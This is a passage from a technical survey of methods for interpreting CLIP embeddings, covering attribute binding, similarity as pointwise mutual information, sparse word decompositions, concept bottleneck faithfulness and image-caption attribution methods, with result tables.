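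$$i(x_a, y_b) \;\propto\; (1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b) \;\propto\; i(x_b, y_a)$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are constants. The two arrangements have the same embedding.

The derivation explains why an additive model fails, but it considers only the single best position, while a whole region of positions meets its requirements, which are only that some cosines be larger than others. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the two arrangements have a cosine of 0.98, and a shift that small need not change which objects an image is closest to. The proof allows for random deviations from the sum, but not for a systematic deviation that encodes which attribute belongs to which object.

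Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't repair them, because a projection can't separate identical vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix is such a projection, but it works on familiar pairs because the vectors differ slightly. C²LIP improves binding with separate encoders, which is also evidence that the repair is not strictly impossible.

Kang and colleagues' alternative keeps all the tokens. It computes the cosine similarity between every text token and every image patch, then passes the resulting grid to a small convolutional network trained on about 20,000 examples. Words such as "left of" get fixed rows in the grid because their similarities to the image patches carry little information. The table compares a version trained on COCO with SigLIP and with CLIP's ViT-B/16, on which it is based.

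| Test | Chance | CLIP | SigLIP | Token grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of two fruits or vegetables | 50% | 63.1% | 53.6% | 95.7% |
| CLEVR, captions naming one object | 25% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 39.9% |
| ARO attribution | 50% | 61.8% | 48.4% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations (What'sUp) | 25% | 30.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO images) | 25% | 41.5% | 26.3% | 48.6% |

SigLIP does no better than CLIP on any of these tests, so replacing the softmax loss with a sigmoid loss does not solve the problem. The below-chance scores on CLEVR may have the same cause as the purple lemon, since those captions name only one object. The gains from the grid show that the tokens contain useful information about layout and binding, although a trained scorer has an advantage over a plain cosine.

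### Choosing questions for a text probe

A caption can be used as a text probe to test whether a concept is present in an image. If the image contains one object, the caption can also test for that object's colour. CLIP scored 92.9% on this task with single fruits and vegetables. If the image contains several objects, a high score for "a red cube" may mean only that it contains something red and a cube. Labels for parts of the model have the same ambiguity. An attention head whose best-fitting label is "a red car" may respond to red, to cars or to both separately.

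An easy way to test whether the embeddings keep track of which attribute belongs to which object is to swap the attributes in a caption. If "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" score about the same with an image, the score reflects the words and not their arrangement. The captions should name all the main objects in the image, because otherwise a colour word could raise the score by matching an object that the caption leaves out.

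Equal scores do not show that the image embedding lacks information about which attribute belongs to which object, since a trained probe may still recover it. Answering questions about binding therefore requires labelled examples or a matrix fitted to the relevant pairs.

Negated captions are even harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues argue that the embedding of "not a cat" would have to point in the opposite direction from that of "a cat". But reversing two vectors leaves their cosine unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" would be no more alike than "a cat" and "a dog", even though both negations are true of almost everything. Searching for low scores with "a beach" is a safer way to find images without a beach than searching for high scores with "no beach".

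## Describing an image embedding with words

The text encoder makes it possible to compare any word with any image, so a simple way to describe an image embedding is to score a long list of words against it and keep the highest-scoring ones. But because of the training loss, a high score does not always mean that the image shows what the word names.

### What a similarity score estimates

For each image in a batch, the CLIP loss rewards the model for picking the right caption. Write $p(T\mid I)$ for the probability that image $I$ comes with caption $T$ on the web, and $p(T)$ for how common the caption is overall. The right caption is a draw from $p(T\mid I)$, while the other captions in the batch are draws from $p(T)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $T_j$ is the right one is

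$$\frac{p(T_j\mid I)\,/\,p(T_j)}{\sum_k p(T_k\mid I)\,/\,p(T_k)}$$

The model's estimate of this probability is a softmax over the scaled cosines $t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$. It is exactly right if every $e^{t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}$ is proportional to $p(T\mid I)/p(T)$. Because the loss also includes the reverse task of picking the image for a caption, the factor of proportionality has to be the same for all images and captions. Taking logarithms gives the best possible score:

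$$t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} = \log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It is positive if they occur together more often than by chance, and negative if they do so less often. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) uses this result for the CLIP loss. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) also derives it for yes-or-no losses like SigLIP's, where the constant is the log-odds that a random pair matches. SigLIP's bias starts close to this value.

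The score therefore measures how strongly a picture and a caption go together, which is different from whether a thing is visible. Take some invented rates, and treat the word "snow" as if it were a whole caption. It occurs in 2% of captions overall, in 20% of captions for ski lifts photographed with no snow in the frame, and in 4% of captions for streets with a little snow on the ground. The pointwise mutual information is

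$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.02} \approx 2.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.04}{0.02} \approx 0.7$$

so the picture without snow scores higher. At CLIP's scale of 100, the difference of 1.6 corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.016.

Words for visible things that people don't bother to mention have low pointwise mutual information with the image. If "sky" occurs in 3% of all captions and in 4% of captions for photographs with a wide blue sky, the value for those photographs is only 0.3.

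Dividing by $p(T)$ also removes the advantage of common captions. Getting the probability of a class from the score therefore requires adding back the logarithm of the class's frequency. The classifier that Uesaka and colleagues analyse includes this term. Zero-shot classification leaves it out, which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common.

Real models can only approximate this optimum. Uesaka and colleagues point out that if the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, a table of scores between many images and many captions has a rank of at most $d+1$, where the extra 1 comes from the constant. The limit is 769 for ViT-L/14, while the true table could have a much higher rank. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) adds that pointwise mutual information is minus infinity for pairs that never occur, which a bounded similarity can't match. It concludes that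 useful representations do not depend on learning pointwise mutual information. The bound on similarity matters less for CLIP, whose scaled cosines can range from −100 to 100.

Uesaka and colleagues also trained models that represent each input as a set of weighted points, with a similarity that can in principle get arbitrarily close to the optimum. With 12 million training pairs, the average accuracy of linear classifiers on 13 datasets rose from 77.9% to 79.1%. The improvement is small, so the limited number of dimensions may not lower the accuracy of ordinary CLIP models much on such tasks.

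### Scores for parts that are out of view

From the snow example, we would expect CLIP to be poor at telling whether a typical part of an object is in the picture. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with bird parts in CUB (a bird species dataset), object parts in ImageNet, and elements such as arches and domes in MonumAI (a monument dataset). For each concept, they compared three sets of images: images of a class with the concept visible, images of the same class without it visible, and images of a different class that never has it. They drew random samples ten times for each combination. The table shows the average scores, which are cosines multiplied by 100.

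| Dataset | Concept in view | Same class, not in view | Different class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

Changing the class lowers the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, while removing the part from view changes it by less than 0.2. The score for "beak" mostly measures whether the picture shows a bird that people associate with beaks. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination.

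The failure rate is the share of cases in which images without the concept had a higher average score than images with it. Because it compares averages of sets, a rate of 40–50% does not mean that CLIP misjudges that share of single photographs. For single photographs, the researchers measured the area under the curve and found values between 0.49 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. They also note that images in which a part is out of view are more often close-ups, which may score higher for other reasons. This confound could account for some of the failures, but a reliable detector of parts would be less affected by it.

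### Writing an embedding as a short list of words

Scoring each word separately has a further drawback, which is that the top of the list fills up with near-synonyms. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead look for a few words whose embeddings add up to the image embedding. Their method needs no training and works as follows:

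1. Take the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M. Drop words that are nearly identical to others, and phrases that are close to the average of their two words.
2. Embed the vocabulary with the text encoder, subtract the average word embedding, and rescale each vector to length 1. The results are the columns of a matrix $C$.
3. Subtract the average image embedding, computed on COCO, from the embedding of the image and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $z$.
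4. Find the non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_k w_k$$

The subtraction deals with the modality gap. Without centring, all text embeddings lie in roughly the same region, and sums of them with non-negative weights stay there and cannot reach the image embeddings. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the list short, and values of 0.2 to 0.3 usually leave 5 to 20 words.

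The regression can select different words than ranking them by score. For example, let $z = (0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, with "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "grass" at (0, 1, 0) and "puppy" at (0.9, 0, 0.44). The separate scores are 0.80 for "dog", 0.72 for "puppy" and 0.60 for "grass", so the top two words are "dog" and "puppy". With $\lambda = 0.2$, the regression gives "dog" a weight of 0.6, "grass" 0.4 and "puppy" 0. "Puppy" gets no weight because it overlaps so much with "dog" that adding it would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty.

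Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly, but the words matched human captions less well because many of those with negative weights named things that were not in the image.

The method assumes that an image's embedding is roughly a sum of the embeddings of its contents. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and fitted the composite's embedding as a weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings. The weights were close to a half each, as expected, but the cosine between the sum and the true embedding was only about 0.76, which leaves roughly 42% of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.76²). Some of that may come from the blank areas. In the same test with two joined captions, the cosine was 0.88.

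### How much accuracy a few words keep

To find out how much information the lists keep, Bhalla and colleagues turned them back into embeddings of the original size and classified those with linear probes. The table shows probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32.

| Words per image | 3 | 6 | 23 | 117 | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on full embeddings | 96% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
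| Probe trained on SpLiCE embeddings | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | – |

On MIT States, a dataset of objects in various conditions, four words per image gave 88.3%, the same as the full embedding. With 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets dropped only slightly.

The CIFAR-100 numbers are surprisingly high, given that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has a zero-shot accuracy of about 62% on that dataset. They may come from a more lenient measure than the share of images classified correctly. Many class names, such as "woman" and "camel", are also common words, so a list of three words can contain the answer. ImageNet is a harder test because it has classes such as "red-breasted merganser" that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised ImageNet accuracy considerably.

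Embeddings reconstructed from words were often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly noise. It could also contain information that a list of words can't express, such as the layout of the scene or which colour belongs to which object. The lists keep what a classifier needs to tell common classes apart, but they don't fully describe the embedding.

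Word descriptions of image embeddings are useful for finding patterns that someone can then check. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". Researchers looked through the 600 images of women and found at least 70 in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. For monarch butterflies in ImageNet, the concepts included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images for that class show purple flowers.

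The lists also make it possible to edit embeddings. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in celebrity portraits, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit removed much of the information about glasses available to a classifier, but the test does not show that the words account for how the original CLIP embedding represents glasses.

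### Classifiers built from named concepts

Concept bottlenecks make the words part of the classifier. The model first turns an image's features $\phi(I)$ into one score per concept, and a linear layer then uses only these scores to choose the class:

$$a = W_C\,\phi(I), \qquad \text{class} = \arg\max_k\,[W_F\,a]_k$$

Each row of $W_C$ belongs to a named concept, and $W_F$ shows how much each concept counts for each class. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Researchers have since found several ways to avoid this:

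- **Post-hoc concept bottlenecks** (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) keep a trained image model fixed. They learn a direction for each concept from a separate collection of labelled images or, for a model like CLIP, use the text embedding of the concept's name.
- **Label-free concept bottlenecks** (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) work with any image model. A language model lists concepts for each class, CLIP scores every training image against them, and the bottleneck learns to reproduce the scores.
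- **LaBo** (2023) asks GPT-3 what each class looks like and uses CLIP's similarity scores with the resulting descriptions as the concepts.

All of these can be accurate, but accuracy says little about whether the concept scores deserve their names. Imagine features with two coordinates, $(u, v)$, and two meaningless "concepts" that compute $u+v$ and $u-v$. A classifier that needs $u$ can add the two scores and halve the result. In general, if there are at least as many independent concept directions as feature dimensions, the choice

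$$W_F = W\,W_C^{+}$$

reproduces any linear classifier $W$ exactly, where $W_C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_C$. The 2024 paper that introduced VLG-CBM, another concept bottleneck, showed that the expected error of random concepts falls to zero as their number approaches the number of dimensions.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that even fewer random concepts can be enough. If the features vary along only $m$ directions, which can be far fewer than the number of dimensions, one can reconstruct them fully from $m$ random scores. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose steadily with the number of random concepts. Bottlenecks with real concepts from the usual sources did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random ones.

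### Descriptions and random words

Menon and Vondrick (2022) proposed a simpler use of language models, which needs no trained classifier. GPT-3 lists visual descriptions for each class, and CLIP scores the image against sentences such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The score of class $c$ is the average over its set of descriptions $D_c$:

$$\text{score}(I,c) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}_{c,d}$$

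Here $\mathbf{y}_{c,d}$ is the embedding of the sentence that combines class name $c$ with description $d$. The method improves accuracy and seems to explain each decision, since one can look up which descriptions scored highest.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, noticed many descriptions of little use, such as "a sour and spicy smell", or "webbed feet" for Peking duck in a dataset of dishes. They replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, as in "waffle, which has foot loud", and called the result WaffleCLIP. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on eight datasets.

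| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 58.96% |
| Random text and a broad category | 59.47% |
| Random text, GPT-3 descriptions and a broad category | 60.21% |

Random text helped as much as descriptions of the class, so most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over many sentences, which reduces the effect of any single wording. Accuracy fell when Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching description of each class instead of the average. If CLIP recognised classes by their described details, a close match with one of those details should have been good evidence for that class.

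The descriptions did slightly better than random text with two other CLIP models (69.14% against 68.95% for ViT-L/14, and 54.77% against 54.20% for a ResNet-50), and the best result in the table includes them. The benefit of broad categories is easier to understand, because they resolve ambiguous names. For example, a "boxer" in a list of animals is a dog. However, about 1.0 of the 1.6 points that categories add on their own comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where the category is "land use".

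Given the random-text result, higher accuracy does not support the explanation "it is a waffle because it has a round shape". Every sentence also contains the class name, so a high score may be due more to the word "waffle" than to the shape.

### Checking concepts against known answers

Testing concept scores directly requires images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They built several concept bottlenecks and paired each with two classifiers, one trained on the bottleneck's scores and one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into one of 36 classes. The second classifier can succeed only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

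| Labels used to train the concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost always right, even when the correct rule did little better than the 3% expected by chance. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries and supplies the labels for VLG-CBM, rarely detected these concepts. Its concept accuracy was still high, probably because most concepts are absent from any given image, so "absent" is usually the right label. The researchers attribute its failure to the images, which show geometric shapes on a white background, so it may do much better on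 photographs.

The row with random errors shows that wrong labels are not harmful in themselves. Write $\tilde c$ for the labels used in training, $c^*$ for the true ones and $f(I)$ for the image features. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on $\tilde c$ pulls the concept directions away from the right answer in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(I) - c^*(I))\otimes f(I)\big]$$

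which is the average product of each label error with each feature. Errors unrelated to the features cancel out. If the labels say "boat" whenever there is water, the errors occur exactly when the water features are active, and the bottleneck learns to call water a boat.

Pointwise mutual information produces errors of this kind because it gives high scores to whatever usually appears with the concept. The measured correlations between errors and features were similar for both sources of labels, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.142 for Grounding DINO. The lower correlation favors Grounding DINO, as does its higher concept accuracy, but the correct rule worked far better with CLIP's labels, so the correlation alone is not enough to choose between them.

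When concepts are learned from a separate image collection, the researchers propose checking how well they will transfer by training a classifier to tell that collection from the new task's images. This check needs no concept labels for the new task. The more easily the classifier told the two collections apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This result also comes from the synthetic data.

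### Attempts to repair the concept scores

Kazmierczak and colleagues try to keep only the part of a score that comes from the object itself. Their method, CHILI, starts from the contributions of single heads and patches that Gandelsman and colleagues defined, and turns each head's contributions to the score into a map of the image. A filter removes isolated peaks, which often come from outlier tokens. The method then compares the map $A_{l,h}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$ with outlines $G$ that mark the concept in training images, and gives the head a weight of

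$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}(A_{l,h},\,G)}\big]$$

where IoU is the overlap between the above-average patches and the outline, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Heads that respond to the surroundings get low weights. The new concept score is the weighted sum of all the maps.

| Dataset | Detection, CLIP score | Detection, CHILI | Bottleneck accuracy, CLIP score | Bottleneck accuracy, CHILI |
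|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

The detection columns give the area under the curve for distinguishing images that contain the concept from images of the same class that don't. CHILI improves on the CLIP score everywhere but remains much closer to chance than to reliable detection. It also requires outlines of the concepts, so it loses part of the appeal of a method meant to need no concept labels. CHILI is practical to use because it loses little classification accuracy, but random concepts also classify well, so this result is not evidence that the concepts have become more accurate.

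Another option is to avoid CLIP's scores. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that labels from CLIP can introduce its weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to written words, into another model. They train a small network to map an existing classifier's image features into the space of a text encoder, using only the classifier's predictions and the class names. They can then compare the mapped features with 20,000 common English words. The training includes no labels for a goldfish's colour, so the method may link a goldfish to "orange" mostly because the text encoder associates that word with the class name. A goldfish of another colour could plausibly get the same word.

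Limiting how many concepts a decision may use addresses the problem of random concepts. Reconstructing the features takes many scores at once, so a classifier with only five concepts per decision can't do it. The VLG-CBM paper introduced the number of effective concepts for this purpose, and researchers now compare bottlenecks at a fixed value such as 5. The limit also keeps explanations short enough to read. However, it doesn't correct the individual scores, so a "boat" score that detects water will still do so.

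Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such a limit into a model with two bottlenecks, one after CLIP's image encoder and one after its text encoder. Both produce a score for every concept in a common list. With $a$ for the image's scores and $b$ for the text's, and all negative scores set to zero, the match between them is

$$\frac{e^{\tau}}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top }n} a_k\,b_k$$

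where $\tau$ is a temperature parameter and the sum includes only the $n$ largest products. If an image scores 3 for fur, 2 for a tail and 1 for grass, and the text "dog" scores 2, 2 and 0.5, the products are 6, 4 and 0.5. With $n=2$, fur and tail make up the whole match. New classes need only a text, because the text bottleneck replaces the trained classifier that could exploit meaningless concepts.

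With five effective concepts, the model averaged 71.08% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.48 points more than VLG-CBM. Its accuracy was 3.9% lower on average than ordinary CLIP's after training on the target dataset, and 9.8% lower in zero-shot transfer. In retrieval, it trailed CLIP by 2.5% when searching for images and 9.2% when searching for texts.

The accuracy of the concept scores still depends on how the model learned them. For classification datasets, Shi and colleagues label the training images with an object detector, but they check each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for its class. If "ladder" is listed for fire engines but not for houses, a ladder leaning against a house is labelled absent. The image bottleneck can then learn to give "ladder" a high score when the image shows a fire engine, so the concept score again depends on the class.

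## Which image regions and caption words produce a similarity score

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a heatmap for the class "dog" only has to divide one number among the pixels of one image. A similarity score also depends on a caption. It is a dot product, and every term multiplies a number from the image by a number from the caption:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} = \sum_k x_k\,y_k$$

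A patch's contribution therefore depends on the caption, since the same patch can raise the score with one caption and lower it with another. The heatmaps from the head and patch decomposition keep the caption fixed and divide the score among the patches. One can also keep the image fixed and divide the score among the words. Both are first-order attributions, and neither shows which word matches which patch.

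### Grad-ECLIP, a gradient map for either input

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, use gradients to make first-order maps of images and captions. For images, the method works on the last attention layer, where the class token collects a vector $v_i$ from every position $i$:

$$o = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{C}}\right) v_i$$

Here $q$ and $k_i$ are vectors of length $C$ that the layer computes from the class token and from token $i$, and their dot product determines how much the class token copies from position $i$. The map takes four steps:

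1. Compute the score $S$ of the image and the caption.
2. For each number $o_c$ in the layer's output, compute the gradient $w_c = \partial S/\partial o_c$, which is how fast the score changes with that number. The caption influences the map through these gradients.
3. Rescale the dot products $q\cdot k_i$ so that they run from 0 to 1, and call the results $\lambda_i$. They replace the softmax weights, which are close to zero for most patches.
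4. Give each patch the value

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Suppose a patch has $v_i = (2, 1)$ and $\lambda_i = 0.8$. A caption with gradients (0.5, −0.2) gives the patch a value of 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.64, while a caption with gradients (−0.1, 0.3) gives it 0.08.

The text version does the same with the end-of-sentence token, whose final state becomes the caption embedding. The text version adds up the maps from the last eight layers. For images, Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer because adding earlier ones made the maps worse in their tests.

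With the new weights and the ReLU, the values no longer add up to the score. Zhao and colleagues also run the attention layer with a single head instead of CLIP's original heads, which produced maps that highlighted some of the surroundings as well as the object. If CLIP uses those surroundings, the single-head map is cleaner but less faithful to the model.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

To test the maps, Zhao and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance, 0.5% of the image at a time, and measured zero-shot accuracy at each of 100 steps. Accuracy should fall quickly if the pixels ranked highest are the ones that matter. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so accuracy should rise quickly. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet averaged over the steps, with the correct class name as the caption. The last two columns compare the maps with human outlines of the object.

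| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Peak lies on the object | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 57.6% | 34.7% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89.0% | 28.7% |

MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare processed patch vectors with the caption's embedding. CLIPSurgery covers the objects best but is clearly worse than Grad-ECLIP at deletion. Its values are nearly equal across the object, so they don't show which part to delete first.

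Agreement with outlines measures plausibility, or whether a map looks right to people. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that it does not measure faithfulness. Deletion comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but an image with missing pixels is unlike the photographs that CLIP was trained on. Accuracy may fall because the altered image is unfamiliar, even if the deleted pixels were not important in the original. Deletion also tests the map by its effect on accuracy, which depends on differences between the scores of many captions, although the map explains only one caption's score.

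A user study tested whether the maps help people predict which of two captions the model will score higher with an image. Its 34 participants were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. All participants did the task without the maps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

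### How a phrase combines the scores of its words

Zhao and colleagues used the maps to study two-word phrases in 60 COCO images. For each image, they paired a base word such as "horse" with a word that matched the image, such as "young", and one that didn't, such as "white". The map for a phrase closely resembled the sum of the maps for its two words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for matched phrases and 0.95 to 0.98 for mismatched ones. Multiplying the maps worked much worse, but taking the larger of the two values at each position worked nearly as well as adding them, so the evidence for addition in particular is weak.

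The researchers then divided all scores by the score of the base word and tested how well the added word's score predicted the phrase's score. For matched phrases, $R^2$ was 0.61, so the added word's score accounted for 61% of the variation between phrases. For mismatched phrases, it was only 0.11. When a picture contained no white horse, "white horse" scored about the same as "horse", whatever the score of "white" alone.

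A high score for a phrase is therefore weak evidence that every word in it applies. The result fits earlier findings that CLIP often treats captions as bags of words. However, the sample included only 60 images and simple phrases, so the result may not extend to longer captions.

Maps for single words suggest that some kinds of words matter more than others. On 50 CLEVR images, maps for colour words overlapped best with the right objects, followed by those for shape, material and size words. Maps for location words overlapped much less. In COCO captions, words that people rated as more concrete also had higher average importance, and concreteness explained 32% of the variation in importance among 1,000 common words.

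### A value for every pair of region and word

Second-order attribution divides the score among pairs of inputs. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start with two uninformative inputs, a black image $I'$ and a caption $T'$ of padding tokens, and compute

$$S(I,T) - S(I',T) - S(I,T') + S(I',T')$$

This combination removes whatever the image or the caption adds regardless of the other. To divide the rest, write $u$ and $v$ for the numbers that represent the image and the caption at some layer, and $u'$ and $v'$ for those of the uninformative inputs. The method moves from $u'$ to $u$ in 50 equal steps. At each step it computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast every number in the embedding changes with every number in $u$. The average of these tables is $J$, and the same procedure for the caption gives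 $K$. The value for a pair of numbers is

$$A_{ij} = (u_i-u'_i)\Big(\sum_k J_{ki}\,K_{kj}\Big)(v_j-v'_j)$$

where $k$ runs over the dimensions of the shared embedding space. Adding up all the values that belong to the same patch and the same caption token leaves one number per pair. The two Jacobians can be computed separately because neither encoder receives the other's input.

Take an invented picture of a dog and a ball, with a score of 0.28:

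| | "dog" | "ball" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Ball region | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Column sum | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The row sums give a heatmap of the image, and the column sums give the importance of each word. Neither shows that the dog region matches "dog". If the four values were instead 0.07, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.02, the dog region would match mainly "ball" and the ball region mainly "dog", but all the sums would be the same.

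The values add up to the score only if the three scores with uninformative inputs are close to zero. CLIP's training doesn't ensure this, because its loss depends only on differences between scores. If the black image scored 0.18 with the caption, the padding scored 0.15 with the image, and the black image scored 0.20 with the padding, the table would add up to 0.28 − 0.18 − 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.15, leaving out 0.13 of the 0.28 score.

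Moeller and colleagues tested whether the values for an object's name are highest on that object in the image. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO, the highest value fell inside the object's bounding box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method. The same architecture trained on LAION reached 63.3%, which rose to 83.2% after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on COCO.

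In images with two different objects, an object's name had a positive value with that object 97.1% of the time and a negative value with the other object 65.6% of the time. An object can therefore lower the similarity score when paired with a word that names something else. The researchers also replaced an object's name in captions with a plausible wrong one. On a small hand-checked set from COCO, both the similarity score and the value for the object's region fell in about 95% of cases.

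About half of the cases in which less than 20% of the positive attribution fell inside the box came from scenes whose objects often appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. In the LAION model, the average share inside the box was 92% for sheep but 7% for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues treat such cases as the model's failure to connect a word with its object. But a faithful attribution would fall on the snow if the score for "snowboard" comes from the snow.

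The method usually works on the second-to-last hidden layer, so the value for a patch can also reflect pixels outside that patch. The same is true of the direct-effect terms of the attention heads.

### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of image patches and caption tokens and records the score each time. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the score from the set $M$ of visible patches and tokens:

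$$\hat S(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The constant $e_0$ is the predicted score with everything hidden, $e_i$ is the effect of one patch or token, and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction of two. Pairs can also consist of two patches or two words, which Moeller and colleagues' method leaves out when it explains an image-caption score. FIxLIP chooses the values that minimise

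$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[(S(M)-\hat S(M))^2\big]$$

where each patch or token stays visible with probability $p$. With only one patch and one word, their interaction is the score with both visible, minus the two scores with one visible, plus the score with neither. This is the same combination that Moeller and colleagues start from. With more patches and words, the interaction is an average of this quantity over random choices of what else is visible.

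When every possible mask is included, these values predict the masked scores at least as well, on average, as any others in a formula of this form. Patches or words with identical effects get equal values, and a patch or word whose effect never depends on the others gets interaction values of zero. These properties don't guarantee that the values add up exactly to the intact pair's score, or that the formula is accurate when the score depends on combinations of three or more patches or words.

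At $p=0.5$, half of the input is missing on average, so most images may look unnatural. Raising $p$ to 0.7 keeps more of the input and improved the explanations when less than half of the input was deleted. When more than half was deleted, $p=0.3$ worked better.

The method takes a lot of computation because the number of possible masks doubles with every added patch or token. For ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are also 25,425 interactions to estimate. Because the image and text encoders run separately, every masked image can be paired with every masked caption, so 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions give 2.1 million scores from 3,072 encoder runs. This made the model's part of the computation over 20 times faster and the whole method about five times faster. For larger inputs, Baniecki and colleagues estimate interactions only among the most important patches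 and tokens, such as the top 72.

The interactions can reveal surprising matches. In one image, the strongest interaction was between the caption word "doll" and a patch containing the written word "dollar". A first-order map could have highlighted the patch without showing that it matched "doll".

### When two tests rank the methods differently

Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote captions that named one to four of the objects. An explanation should give a word positive values with its own object and negative values elsewhere in the image. The table shows the share of the total attribution that fits this pattern for CLIP's ViT-B/32. Random values would score 25%.

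| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 68% | 45% | 33% | 28% |
| Moeller and colleagues | 73% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
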